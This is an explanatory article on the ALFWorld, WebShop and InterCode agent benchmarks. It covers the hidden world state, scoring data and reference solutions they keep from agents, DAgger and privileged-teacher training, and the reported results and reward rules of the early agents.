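# ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode: agent benchmarks, their hidden ground truth, and the training methods they can test

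## What interactive benchmarks hide from the agent

ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode are benchmarks for language-model agents. In each, a large language model reads a description of a situation, writes an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a set of simulated homes into text games about household chores. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a shopping website with real product listings, where the agent must buy a product that meets a customer's written specification. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) puts coding problems in a live terminal, a database and a Python interpreter, so the agent can run a command and see the output before it submits an answer.

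All three benchmarks must store information that the agent never sees. A text game cannot respond to "open the drawer" without a record of what the drawer contains, and a shop cannot grade a purchase without a record of what the customer wanted. Researchers have trained agents with these records, either by having a teacher use them to correct the agent or by computing rewards from them. Such records are usually called privileged information, meaning information available to some component of training but not to the agent at test time. How much it helps depends on what information the agent lacks.

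### A mug in a closed microwave

*Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) introduces a training method for agents using the task "heat the mug and put it in the cabinet". In ALFWorld, a game of this kind opens with the goal and a list of the places in the room that can hold things, such as cabinets, drawers, a fridge and a microwave, but not their contents. So the agent goes to a cabinet, reads that it is closed, opens it, reads what is inside, and moves on to the next place if there is no mug. Once it has the mug, it only has to go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to the cabinet and put the mug inside.

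The game engine stores the whole situation as a list of facts. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can open. An agent standing there reads only that it has arrived and that the microwave is closed. It would read the same line in another game where the mug is in a drawer across the room. An agent that could see the list of facts would open the microwave in the first game and walk to the drawer in the second. Without the list, it has to do the same thing in both games unless it read something earlier that distinguishes them.

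Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in any of twenty closed places, and the agent needs two commands to check each one, one to go there and one to open it. The agent will open 10.5 places on average and use 21 commands on the search, while a player with the list of facts would use two. Choudhury and Sodhi allow 30 commands for the whole task. An agent that has the real skill of knowing where mugs usually are will do better than this average, but it will still be guessing.

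### The decision process

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, however the situation came about. "Partially observable" means that the agent does not see the state. Choudhury and Sodhi write the model as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T}, r \rangle$:

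- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. One state is a complete description of the situation, such as the engine's list of facts. Because the agent does not see it, it is the hidden state.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here text commands such as "open drawer 2".
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, the texts that come back after an action.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Opening the microwave swaps the fact "closed" for the fact "open" and leaves the mug where it was.
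- $r$ is the reward, a number for taking a given action in a given state.

The tuple does not explicitly include the rule that turns a state into an observation. In ALFWorld, the engine produces observations by filling in sentence templates with whatever is visible from where the agent stands.

An episode is one attempt at one task. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the transition function produces $s_{t+1}$. The episode ends when the agent finishes or reaches the step limit. The agent has only the history, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, o_t)$, so its policy, the rule by which it acts, is a function of that history, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. A policy that read only the latest observation would keep opening the same empty drawer. Shridhar and colleagues therefore gave their agent a memory of recent observations,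 and Choudhury and Sodhi paste the history into the language model's prompt. Some set-ups add an admissible-action list, the commands that are valid at that moment, which the environment computes from the hidden state.

Rewards are sparse in these benchmarks. WebShop gives a single reward between 0 and 1 when the agent clicks "Buy", and InterCode does the same when the agent submits. The usual metric is the success rate, the share of episodes that earn the full reward. WebShop also has a task score, the average reward times 100, which gives credit for partly correct purchases.

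An agent that can read $s_t$ has a far easier problem, because the POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process and the history no longer matters. Choudhury and Sodhi base their method on this difference. During training, they give the state to a teacher but not to the student, the model that must later act on its own.

### Learning from reward, from examples and from correction

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The agent plays episodes, and the algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. At the start, however, there is no reward to learn from. Shridhar and colleagues tried it first, with an agent that assembled its commands word by word and received a reward only for a finished task. By their estimate, the chance of randomly producing a valid command ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long was about $7 \times 10^{-44}$, and the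 agent made no meaningful progress. Today's language models can write a valid command before any such training, so that estimate does not apply to them. They still have to learn which of thirty actions raised or lowered the single reward given at the end.

Behaviour cloning trains a student on examples from an expert instead of a reward. The student learns to predict the action the expert took in each situation. For a pretrained language model, this is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on pairs of inputs and outputs. Here the input is the history and the output is the expert's next action.

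Behaviour cloning is weak because its examples come from competent experts. An expert never puts the wrong object in the microwave, so no demonstration shows that mistake or how to correct it. A student that makes the mistake faces a history unlike anything in its training data. It is then likely to make another, which takes it even further from that data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how bad this can get. If the student disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, the task lasts $T$ steps, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then the student's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the student has $T$ chances to leave the expert's path, each with probability $\epsilon$,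 and after leaving it may go wrong on every remaining step, of which there can be nearly $T$. With a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the bound is an extra penalty of 9, compared with 0.3 if mistakes stayed isolated. Some problems do reach this worst case.

Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first round is behaviour cloning. In each later round, the student acts, and the expert labels every situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The data therefore include situations caused by the student's own mistakes, such as a microwave with the wrong object in it. The student then trains on all the data collected so far. The final policy is the version that did best on held-out tasks.

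With enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost falls to roughly $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on the situations the students reached, and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always undo a mistake in two steps, the 9 in the example becomes 0.6, plus the constant. An expert can easily recover from opening the wrong drawer, but not from buying the wrong product in WebShop, which ends the episode. In the worst case, $u$ grows with the length of the task and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears.

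Across all six ALFWorld task types, Shridhar and colleagues' agent solved 19% of test games in familiar rooms and 22% in new rooms after training with DAgger, roughly double the 10% and 9% solved by an identical network that learned from recorded demonstrations. Their headline figures for DAgger, 40% and 37%, are higher because they include retrying failed commands with alternative wordings at test time.

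DAgger requires two things of the expert. First, it must be available in every situation the student reaches, and these situations are often harder than the original task. For example, the expert may have to notice the wrong object in the microwave and remove it before continuing with the mug. An expert with access to the hidden state can do this easily, thousands of times. Second, some policy available to the student must be able to match the expert's choices, or $\epsilon$ cannot become small. Access to the hidden state can make this harder, because the expert may make choices that nothing in the history justifies. The realizability gap is the distance between the expert's choices and the closest match available to the student.

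### World state, scoring data and reference solutions

Privileged information comes in three forms, with different uses. World state describes how things currently are, such as the mug being in the microwave. The software updates it after every action, so it stays correct throughout an episode, and a teacher can consult it even after the student has made mistakes. It does not include a plan, so the teacher still has to work out that the microwave must be open before the mug can come out.

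Scoring data specify what will earn reward. A WebShop customer may ask for sneakers that are good in the rain, while the reward function checks for the attribute "waterproof" in a record that the agent never sees. A teacher with that record can tell whether the product on the screen meets the requirements, but not which search will find a better one.

A reference solution solves the task outright, whether it is a correct command, a program patch, or a full sequence of actions. It is the most direct help and also the most brittle. A sequence of actions planned from the initial state is of little use once the student has carried the mug somewhere else, and a single correct answer doesn't show which other answers are equally good.

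Reference solutions and scoring data can overlap. InterCode's reward function compares the effect of the agent's commands with the effect of the stored solution, so the solution is also scoring data. WebShop stores the product that an annotator used to write the customer's request. That product is scoring data and very nearly a solution, because buying it with the right options would earn full reward. Any component that acts or judges with access to such data, whether a teacher or a grading script, is an oracle.

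| Benchmark | What the agent sees | What stays hidden | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The goal, a list of the places in the room, and a line or two of text after each action | World state: the place and condition of every object | The game engine, to update the game and produce observations; the teacher of Choudhury and Sodhi, which also receives a reference solution |
| WebShop | The customer's request and the text of the current page | Scoring data: each product's attributes, those the request calls for, and the product behind the request | The reward function, at purchase; the teacher of Choudhury and Sodhi |
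| InterCode | The request and the output of each command | Reference solution: a correct Bash command or SQL query. For Python tasks, unit tests (scoring data). Also files and tables the agent has not yet looked at | The reward function, at submission; in the Bash tasks, the teacher of Choudhury and Sodhi |

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language-model agents. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, set it out in 2006 in the afterword to a new edition of one of his books. He called it "Learning Using Hidden Information" there, according to *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009). In the later version in *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015), each training example consists of the input, the correct answer and a teacher's extra remarks, which are missing at test time. Their example is a program that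 sorts biopsy images into cancer and non-cancer. During training it can also use the pathologist's written report, but in the operating theatre, where there is no time to ask a pathologist, it has only the image. They calculate that, in an idealised case, a learner given perfect hints would need 320 examples to reach a guarantee that otherwise takes 100,000. They add that no real teacher could supply such hints.

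Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) gave the idea its present form, with a teacher model and a student model, in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*. The teacher learns from the reports, while the student sees only the images and learns to reproduce the teacher's graded judgements along with the true labels. The researchers point out that the student need not reconstruct the report, since predicting a pathologist's prose from an image is probably harder than spotting the cancer.

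In robotics the student also had to act, so it had to deal with the results of its own mistakes. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) first trained a driving program that read the simulator's map of lanes, traffic lights and other road users, then used it to teach a second program that had only a camera. The teacher could label any situation the student drove into, which is DAgger with a privileged expert. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) did something similar with a four-legged robot. The teacher had exact knowledge of the simulated ground and the robot's contact with it, while the student had only a history of readings from its joints and a motion sensor. Reinforcement learning without the teacher had failed within a reasonable training time. The student later walked through mud, snow and running water, none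 of which were in the simulator. According to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024), "learning by cheating" came to be called "privileged learning" in this work on walking robots.

ALFWorld differs from these cases because the student's observations can lack the information its teacher uses. Most of what the driving teacher reads off the map also appears somewhere in the camera image, and slippery ground changes how the legs move, so in both cases the student can learn to extract the information. In ALFWorld, the text doesn't show that a mug is in a cabinet until the agent opens it. The student can learn where mugs tend to be and how to search without wasting steps, but it cannot learn to copy a teacher that walks straight to the right cabinet.

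## ALFWorld: household tasks with a symbolic world state

ALFWorld can hide a mug in a cabinet because its games are copies of scenes from a robot simulator, which has to place every object before it can draw the room. The scenes come from *ALFRED* (2020), a benchmark for robots that carry out household instructions. An ALFRED robot receives camera images and moves by small commands, such as one step ahead or a turn to the left. It works in 120 simulated rooms, thirty each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Crowd workers described the goal of each task and wrote step-by-step directions for reaching it. ALFWorld leaves out the directions, so the agent has to work out the steps itself. It also excludes tasks that involve slicing food or carrying things in a bowl.

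### Facts, rules and sentences

Each scene becomes a game in TextWorld, an engine for text adventures. The engine keeps its list of facts in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for describing problems to planning programs. Each fact applies a predicate to one or more things, as in closed(microwave) or in(mug, microwave). The engine treats any statement missing from the list as false.

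PDDL also expresses the rules of the game. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023) gives the preconditions as short lines of code. To open a drawer, the agent must have it in view and the drawer must be closed. To take an object, the agent must have it in view and have empty hands. To clean an object, the agent must be holding it. After each valid command, a planning program called Fast Downward updates the list of facts. If a command breaks the rules, the list stays the same and the agent reads "Nothing happens." The command still uses up a step, as *PACE* (2026) points out.

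A second program picks a sentence template based on the last command and the current state. "Go to" has one template for a surface, one for an open container and one for a closed container. The mug is hidden only because the closed-container template has no slot for the contents.

The goal is a formula over the same kind of facts. *NeSyPr* (2025), which ran ALFWorld with PDDL in place of English, prints several of these formulas. For a clean spatula on the dining table, the game checks

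$$\exists r\,\exists o:\ \text{spatula}(o)\wedge\text{diningtable}(r)\wedge\text{cleanable}(o)\wedge\text{isclean}(o)\wedge\text{inreceptacle}(o,r).$$

Here $o$ is an object and $r$ is a receptacle, the benchmark's word for any place that can hold an object. The goal can be met with any spatula and any dining table. The formula covers only the final state, so a roundabout solution is as valid as a direct one. Heating tasks have "ishot" in place of "isclean", and plain placing tasks have neither.

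### A cloth for the bathtub

One example game in Shridhar and colleagues' paper takes place in a bathroom. The opening text lists seventeen places, including six drawers, two sinks and a countertop, and gives the goal "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The middle column below shows, in shortened PDDL, the facts that matter to the task and how the rules change them.

| Command | Hidden state | What the agent reads |
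|---|---|---|
| (start) | in(cloth 1, countertop 1); in(candle 1, drawer 5); closed(drawer 5) | The seventeen places and the goal |
| go to drawer 5 | adds at(player, drawer 5) | The drawer is closed |
| open drawer 5 | open(drawer 5) replaces closed(drawer 5) | The drawer holds a candle |
| close drawer 5 | closed(drawer 5) returns | The drawer is closed again |
| go to countertop 1 | at(player, countertop 1) replaces the old position | Two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle |
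| take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | holds(player, cloth 1) replaces in(cloth 1, countertop 1) | The agent has picked up the cloth |
| go to sinkbasin 1 | at(player, sinkbasin 1) | The basin is empty |
| clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1 | adds isclean(cloth 1) | The agent has cleaned the cloth |
| go to bathtubbasin 1 | at(player, bathtubbasin 1) | A bar of soap |
| put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | in(cloth 1, bathtubbasin 1) replaces holds(player, cloth 1); the goal formula is now true | "You won!" |

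The state includes the cloth's location from the first row, but the agent doesn't read it until the fifth. A player with the list of facts would have skipped the drawer and finished in six commands instead of nine. From the countertop onward, the hidden state would no longer help the agent because it already knows everything it needs.

### Six task types and two test sets

All six types begin with a search. They differ in what the agent must do with the object afterwards.

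| Task type | Example | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
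| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

"Seen" and "unseen" refer to the rooms. A seen game repeats a combination of task type, object, destination and room from training, but the locations and quantities of objects differ. An unseen game takes place in a room that was not used in training, with different furniture and a different layout. Its task type is still one from training, and its pairing of object and destination may also have appeared there.

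Objects also tend to appear in the same kinds of receptacle across games. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, counted how often each kind of object lay in each kind of receptacle in the training games. Their script searches the most common receptacles first and, once it finds the object, follows a fixed recipe for the task type. It solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps and 138 of the 140 seen games in an average of 11.4. The unseen games are therefore not inherently harder, and an agent that does worse on them has probably overfitted to the training rooms.

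Two games with the same goal formula can also differ a good deal in difficulty because of how the goal is worded. For each game, ALFWorld picks one of two templates at random, such as "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin" or "clean some cloth and put it in bathtubbasin". The second lists the steps in order, while the first implies the washing only through the adjective "clean". In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that scores a list of options without writing out any reasoning. They asked it to name the next subgoal at points where the obvious next command was wrong. It was right every time with the second wording and 33% of the time with the first, where its wrong answers always skipped ahead to putting the object in place.

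### The rule-based expert

Shridhar and colleagues wrote a program by hand to serve as the teacher for DAgger. It splits a task into subgoals, which for heating are to find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination and put the object there. It tracks its progress by reading the predicates, and at each step it issues a command that advances the current subgoal. Because it responds to the current state instead of following a fixed plan, it can continue the task after the student makes mistakes.

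The expert can read the predicates and could go straight to the object, but it searches instead. According to Yang, Tang and colleagues, it visits receptacles in the order of a table that records where each type of object usually is. The table is the same in every game, so a student can learn it from examples, and the realizability gap of the expert's search is small.

According to *RoboAgent* (2026), ALFRED's own demonstrations come from a different kind of teacher, the planning algorithm Fast Forward. A planner that works from the complete state has no reason to open an empty drawer, so the gap between it and a student trained on its demonstrations would be wide.

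The expert has to search for objects, and it sometimes runs out of time. It solved 116 of the 140 seen games and 122 of the 134 unseen ones when Yang, Tang and colleagues allowed it 60 steps. Chen and Chen measured 83.6% and 90.3% with 50 steps. Chen and Chen's script shows that all the unseen games were solvable, so the expert was responsible for its failures there. DAgger's guarantee compares the student with its teacher, and this teacher fails about one game in ten in unseen rooms and one in six in seen ones.

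### Training the student

The student is a small neural network, the text-playing part of a larger system called BUTLER. It receives the goal, the opening list of places, the five most recent distinct observations and a running summary of the episode.

Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning alone. It failed because the agent wrote commands word by word, and random words almost never form a valid command, so they turned to an expert. In an early trial, agents that chose from ready-made lists of valid commands overfitted and solved nothing in the simulator. Filling every command template with every object gave too many candidates, thousands per step. The failure thus reflects an untrained network's difficulty in finding valid sentences more than a weakness of reinforcement learning on household tasks. Chen and Chen tested a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model that had learned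 ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, and it solved 91.8% of the unseen games.

At the start of DAgger training, the expert labels every step and also plays the game. An untrained student playing alone would stay stuck near the beginning, and the expert would keep labelling the same few opening situations. The expert's share of the play falls linearly from 100% to 1% over 50,000 episodes, so by the end almost all the data come from situations the student has brought about. A buffer of up to 500,000 episodes keeps the earlier examples available for training, as the growing dataset does in the original algorithm.

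DAgger's headline scores depend on retries at test time. When the game returns "Nothing happens.", the student generates ten alternative commands and tries the five most likely in turn until the game accepts one.

| Student, trained on all six task types | Training games | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger with retries | not measured | 40% | 37% |
| DAgger without retries | 16% | 19% | 22% |
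| Recorded demonstrations, without retries | 9% | 10% | 9% |

Retries account for 21 of the 30 points between the top and bottom rows on seen games, and for 15 of the 28 on unseen games. DAgger accounts for the rest, but it did not help on every kind of task. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate student for each task type and tested it in unseen rooms. Without retries, students trained with DAgger succeeded on 70% of heating tasks, compared with 30% for those trained on demonstrations, but on only 26% of cleaning tasks, compared with 42%. These two sets have only 23 and 31 games, so a single game changes the success rate by three or four points.

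The first column of the table shows that, without retries, the student did no better on the games it had trained on than on new ones. Poor generalisation therefore cannot be the main reason it solved only about one game in six, when its teacher solved most of the games it attempted. A network of that size, starting with little knowledge of language beyond its word representations, had not learned to do what its teacher did.

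### The oracle experiment of 2020

ALFWorld's original purpose was to let a robot learn in text and then act in the simulator, so BUTLER has two more parts. A vision module finds objects in the camera image and describes them using the text game's sentence templates. A movement module turns a command such as "go to fridge 1" into steps and turns, using a map of the room that it receives in advance.

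To find out which part caused failures, Shridhar and colleagues built a second version, BUTLER-Oracle, which receives the true identity of the objects in view and jumps directly to its destination. It gets this privileged information at test time, solely for diagnosis. The information covers only what the camera could show, so the agent must still open drawers to see what is in them.

| Where the agent plays | Seen | Unseen |
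|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect perception and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with BUTLER's own vision and movement | 19% | 10% |
| The same, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

The unseen score in the text game is 35% here and 37% in the previous table because the researchers used different rules to choose among their eight training runs.

The second row of this table is 18 points higher than the third on seen games and 16 points higher on unseen ones. This gap comes from errors of vision and movement, such as an object the detector misses or a robot that collides with the furniture. The first row is another 3 and 9 points higher because the text world differs from the simulated one. For example, TextWorld lets a player put a large pot in a microwave, while the simulator enforces size. Even in the text world, which requires no vision or robot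 movement, the agent lost 60% of seen games and 65% of unseen ones because it chose bad actions.

Results differed widely between task types. On cooling tasks in unseen rooms, the score fell from 91% in text to 27% with perfect perception and movement, then to 19% with BUTLER's own modules, so the text game was a poor model of cooling. On heating tasks in unseen rooms, the score under the same conditions fell from 83% to 60% and then to 16%, so more of the drop came from vision and movement.

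The last row of the table shows how much the agent depended on the template goals. Its success rate fell by more than half on goals written by human annotators, who used 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates lack, including "chill", "rinse" and "washcloth".

Shridhar and colleagues also tested whether text was a useful intermediate step by replacing the written observations with raw image features. One of the two resulting agents solved 10% of seen games and 6% of unseen ones, and the other solved 11% and 5%, compared with BUTLER's 19% and 10%. A further agent, which received only its own past actions, solved no games, because memorised routines fail when the agent cannot tell whether it has found the object.

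These scores are out of date, but the experiment's method is still useful, because replacing one component at a time with a perfect one is a good way to find out where an agent fails.

### Training in text or in the simulator

Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent only in the text game, which leaves out physics, and another only in the simulator, for 50,000 episodes each. They tested both in the simulator with perfect perception and movement. The text-trained agent solved 34.3% of unseen games and 27.1% of seen ones, while the simulator-trained agent solved 23.1% of unseen games and 33.6% of seen ones. A third agent spent three quarters of its training in text and the rest in the simulator, and it solved 23.1% of unseen games and 21.4% of seen ones.

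The ALFWorld paper attributes this to the simulator hindering the expert as well as the agent learning from it. An expert that bumps into a table or can't fit a pan into a cabinet gives worse demonstrations, while the text game lets both focus on the task. Training in text was also about seven times faster, at 6.1 episodes per second against 0.9, so the 50,000 episodes took a little over two hours instead of fifteen.

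The speed advantage is solid, but the advantage in unseen rooms is less certain. The eleven-point difference amounts to fifteen of 134 games, and the researchers reported the peak score on each test set, which favours lucky moments in training. Their oracle experiment also tested an agent that had trained in text and then played in the simulator with perfect perception and movement. It scored 37% on seen games and 26% on unseen ones, compared with 27.1% and 34.3% for the agent in this comparison. Choosing and averaging runs differently was evidently enough to move the unseen score by eight points.

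### Faults in the games

Chen and Chen's script is the best available check on the games, because each win proves that a legitimate solution exists and that the goal formula accepts it. The script solved all 134 unseen games. One of its two failures on the seen games was bad luck. The ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in the script's search order, and the script ran out of steps.

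The other failure exposed a real fault. The CDs the script still needed were on a desk that shares its location with the drawer where the script was standing. The game treated "go to desk 1" as a move to the player's current location and replied "Nothing happens.", so the script never saw what was on the desk. Moving elsewhere first would presumably have solved the problem, but a player couldn't tell that from the reply.

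The game gives that reply for every kind of failure, which is a weakness of the whole interface. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) records an agent whose task was to put a clean cloth on a countertop. Its second command picked up a hand towel. An ALFWorld player can carry only one object, so every later attempt to take something failed, including attempts to take the cloth it needed. At least ten commands got the same reply, and the agent finally asked for a restart, saying it could find no way to clean the towel. The hidden state contained the explanation, holds(player, handtowel 1), throughout. The agent could have recovered this fact from its own history or with the "inventory" command, which lists what the player is carrying.

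The script submits only correct solutions, so it cannot rule out the opposite fault, a goal check that accepts a wrong solution.

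## WebShop: shopping tasks with a hidden target product

ALFWorld's goal check reads facts that the game engine created, so there is no doubt about whether a cloth is clean. WebShop's products are real Amazon listings, and nobody had recorded which of a million listings describe something easy to clean or good for dry skin. Yao and colleagues had to extract those facts from the sellers' text, and some apparent agent failures in WebShop are actually extraction errors.

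### Four kinds of page

The agent sees one page at a time, together with the customer's request.

| Page | What it shows | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Type a query |
| Results | Ten products with their prices | Open a product, or turn to the next or previous ten |
| Item | One product, with options such as size and colour | Select options, open the description or overview, buy |
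| Item detail | The text of the description or overview | Return to the item page |

The agent can return to the search bar from any page. It can either search with a query it writes itself or click a named button, and only one of these is valid at a time. The software can therefore list the admissible actions for every page except the search page. Buying ends the episode, and the buy button exists only on the item page. Agents still try to buy from other pages. In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), one agent did this, received the message "Invalid action!", and repeated the command until its 15 steps ran out.

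The full catalogue has 1,181,436 products in five categories (fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food), with 842,849 distinct options. The published code loads only 1,000 products by default, according to the installation notes from Princeton NLP, which created the benchmark.

The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It compares the query with each product's title, description, overview and options, and shows the top 50 products over five pages. The same query always returns the same results. BM25 doesn't recognise synonyms or abbreviations, so the customer's wording is often a poor query. When Yao and colleagues pasted whole requests into the search bar, the target product appeared on the first page nearly a third of the time, and more than half the time it was not among the 50 results.

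One customer wanted white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that were easy to install. A human shopper first searched in roughly those words, opened a product and went back. Sellers tend to abbreviate dimensions, so the shopper typed "66 x 66 blackout shades", found a product with that size among its options, and earned the full reward. A trained agent searched for shades "65 inches in width", opened one product, bought it without selecting a size, and earned a reward of 0.2.

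### From a product to a request

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote each WebShop request from a product in the catalogue. Yao and colleagues showed the worker the product's title, category, attributes and options. The worker then wrote an instruction for a shopping assistant that mentioned at least one attribute and one option without copying the title, and ticked boxes for the attributes and options mentioned. In the example given to the workers, the product is a set of eye patches and the instruction asks for a large blue one that works on dark circles. Workers earned 15 cents per instruction.

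The product the worker saw is the target. The agent receives only the worker's sentence and a price limit somewhat above the target's price. The boxes the worker ticked are used for scoring. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a teacher that reviews a WebShop agent's actions and can see the target's identifier, type, required attributes and price limit, none of which the agent receives in that form.

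The workers wrote 12,087 requests, which the researchers divided into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. The three sets come from the same distribution, so the test covers new requests for the same kinds of product. *AgentBench* (2023), a suite that includes WebShop, follows the official code in using the first 500 entries as its test set.

To find the attributes, the researchers took each category, listed all the two-word phrases in its titles and descriptions, and ranked them by TF-IDF, a score that is high for phrases frequent in some texts and rare in the rest. They read the top 200 phrases and discarded those that were meaningless ("oz ml") or too vague ("hair color"). They kept phrases such as "dry skin", which can describe what a product is good for. This left 670 attributes, and each product has 3.1 of them on average.

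The agent never sees this list, but the phrases come from text that it can read. A waterproof shoe, for example, will usually have the word "waterproof" on its page. The hidden information in WebShop is therefore much easier to infer than the location of a mug in a closed cabinet. Some attributes, such as "easy to use", give almost no information about a product, while some options, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", are so specific that an agent could find the target from the option alone and ignore the rest of the request.

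### The reward

Suppose the request calls for $n_{\text{att}}$ attributes and $n_{\text{opt}}$ options, and the purchase matches $m_{\text{att}}$ of the attributes and $m_{\text{opt}}$ of the options. Let $m_{\text{price}}$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}.$$

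The fraction is the share of requirements the purchase meets, counting the price limit as one requirement. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$, between 0 and 1, lowers the reward if the purchase is the wrong type of product. Without it, an agent could satisfy a request for butter by buying plant-based meat, since both can be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two.

One customer in Yao and colleagues' paper has four requirements for sneakers: the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole", the color black and blue, and a price under 90 dollars.

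| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | $r_{\text{type}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue, $80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The same sneakers at $95 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Waterproof sneakers with hard soles, in red, $80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5 |
| A waterproof rucksack in black and blue, $80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

The sneakers in the top row don't have to be the target product. The fraction compares the purchase with the request, and the formula uses the target only in the type factor, so any sneakers with the right labels can earn a reward of 1.

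Because the success rate counts only purchases that earn exactly 1, it can differ widely from the task score. An agent that earned 0.75 on every task would score 75 but have a success rate of 0%. One that earned 1 on half its tasks and 0 on the rest would score 50 and have a success rate of 50%.

The type factor printed in the paper's appendix can't be right. It gives 0.5 to a purchase whose title and categories all match the target's, so buying the target itself would earn half the reward. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a later shopping benchmark, describes the rule in WebShop's code. A purchase gets a factor of 1 if the researchers collected it with the same search query as the target, if the two share at least two levels of Amazon's category tree, or if their titles overlap by more than 0.2. Otherwise it gets 0.5. The factor falls to 0.1 if the title overlap is below 0.1, and to 0 if the titles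 have no key words in common.

This rule is loose about categories but strict about titles. The eye patches are listed under "Beauty & Personal Care > Skin Care > Eyes > Wrinkle Pads & Patches", so a face cream also listed under Skin Care would count as the same type if its title was similar enough to avoid the penalty. But one human shopper who was asked for a birthday cake jar candle bought a birthday candle and earned a reward of 0.03. The request had so few requirements that the reward could be this low only if the type factor was 0.1.

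The original WebShop software draws product prices and price limits at random from a range, so the same purchase can be within budget in one run and over it in the next. *ExpeL* (2023), which tested a method for learning from past attempts, replaced the random draws with averages to make its runs repeatable.

### Human shoppers and the agents of 2022

Yao and colleagues compared three main agents with people on the 500 test requests. The simplest is a rule that pastes the whole request into the search bar and buys the first result without selecting any options.

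The second agent learned by behaviour cloning from 1,012 recorded human shopping sessions. It uses a pretrained BART model, trained on 1,421 human searches, to write queries and a pretrained BERT model, trained on 9,558 human clicks, to pick buttons. The agent acts on the current page alone. Adding the previous page and the last five actions to its input lowered its score from 59.9 to 57.3. It also has to choose buttons partly at random. Always taking the most probable button cut its score from about 61 to 45, and the researchers warn that such an agent can get stuck alternating between two pages.

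The third agent's button-picking model was trained further with reinforcement learning on the reward. The query writer stayed fixed, and the agent learned to choose among the query writer's ten best queries. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage did worse than the simple rule.

| | Task score | Success rate | Attributes | Options | Type | Price | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
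| Rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 66.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 3.0 |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 69.3 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 9.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 74.0 | 38.9 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 4.5 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 81.8 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 11.3 |

The four middle columns show the parts of the score. The rule selects no options and gets no credit for them, so its successes must have come from requests that did not name any.

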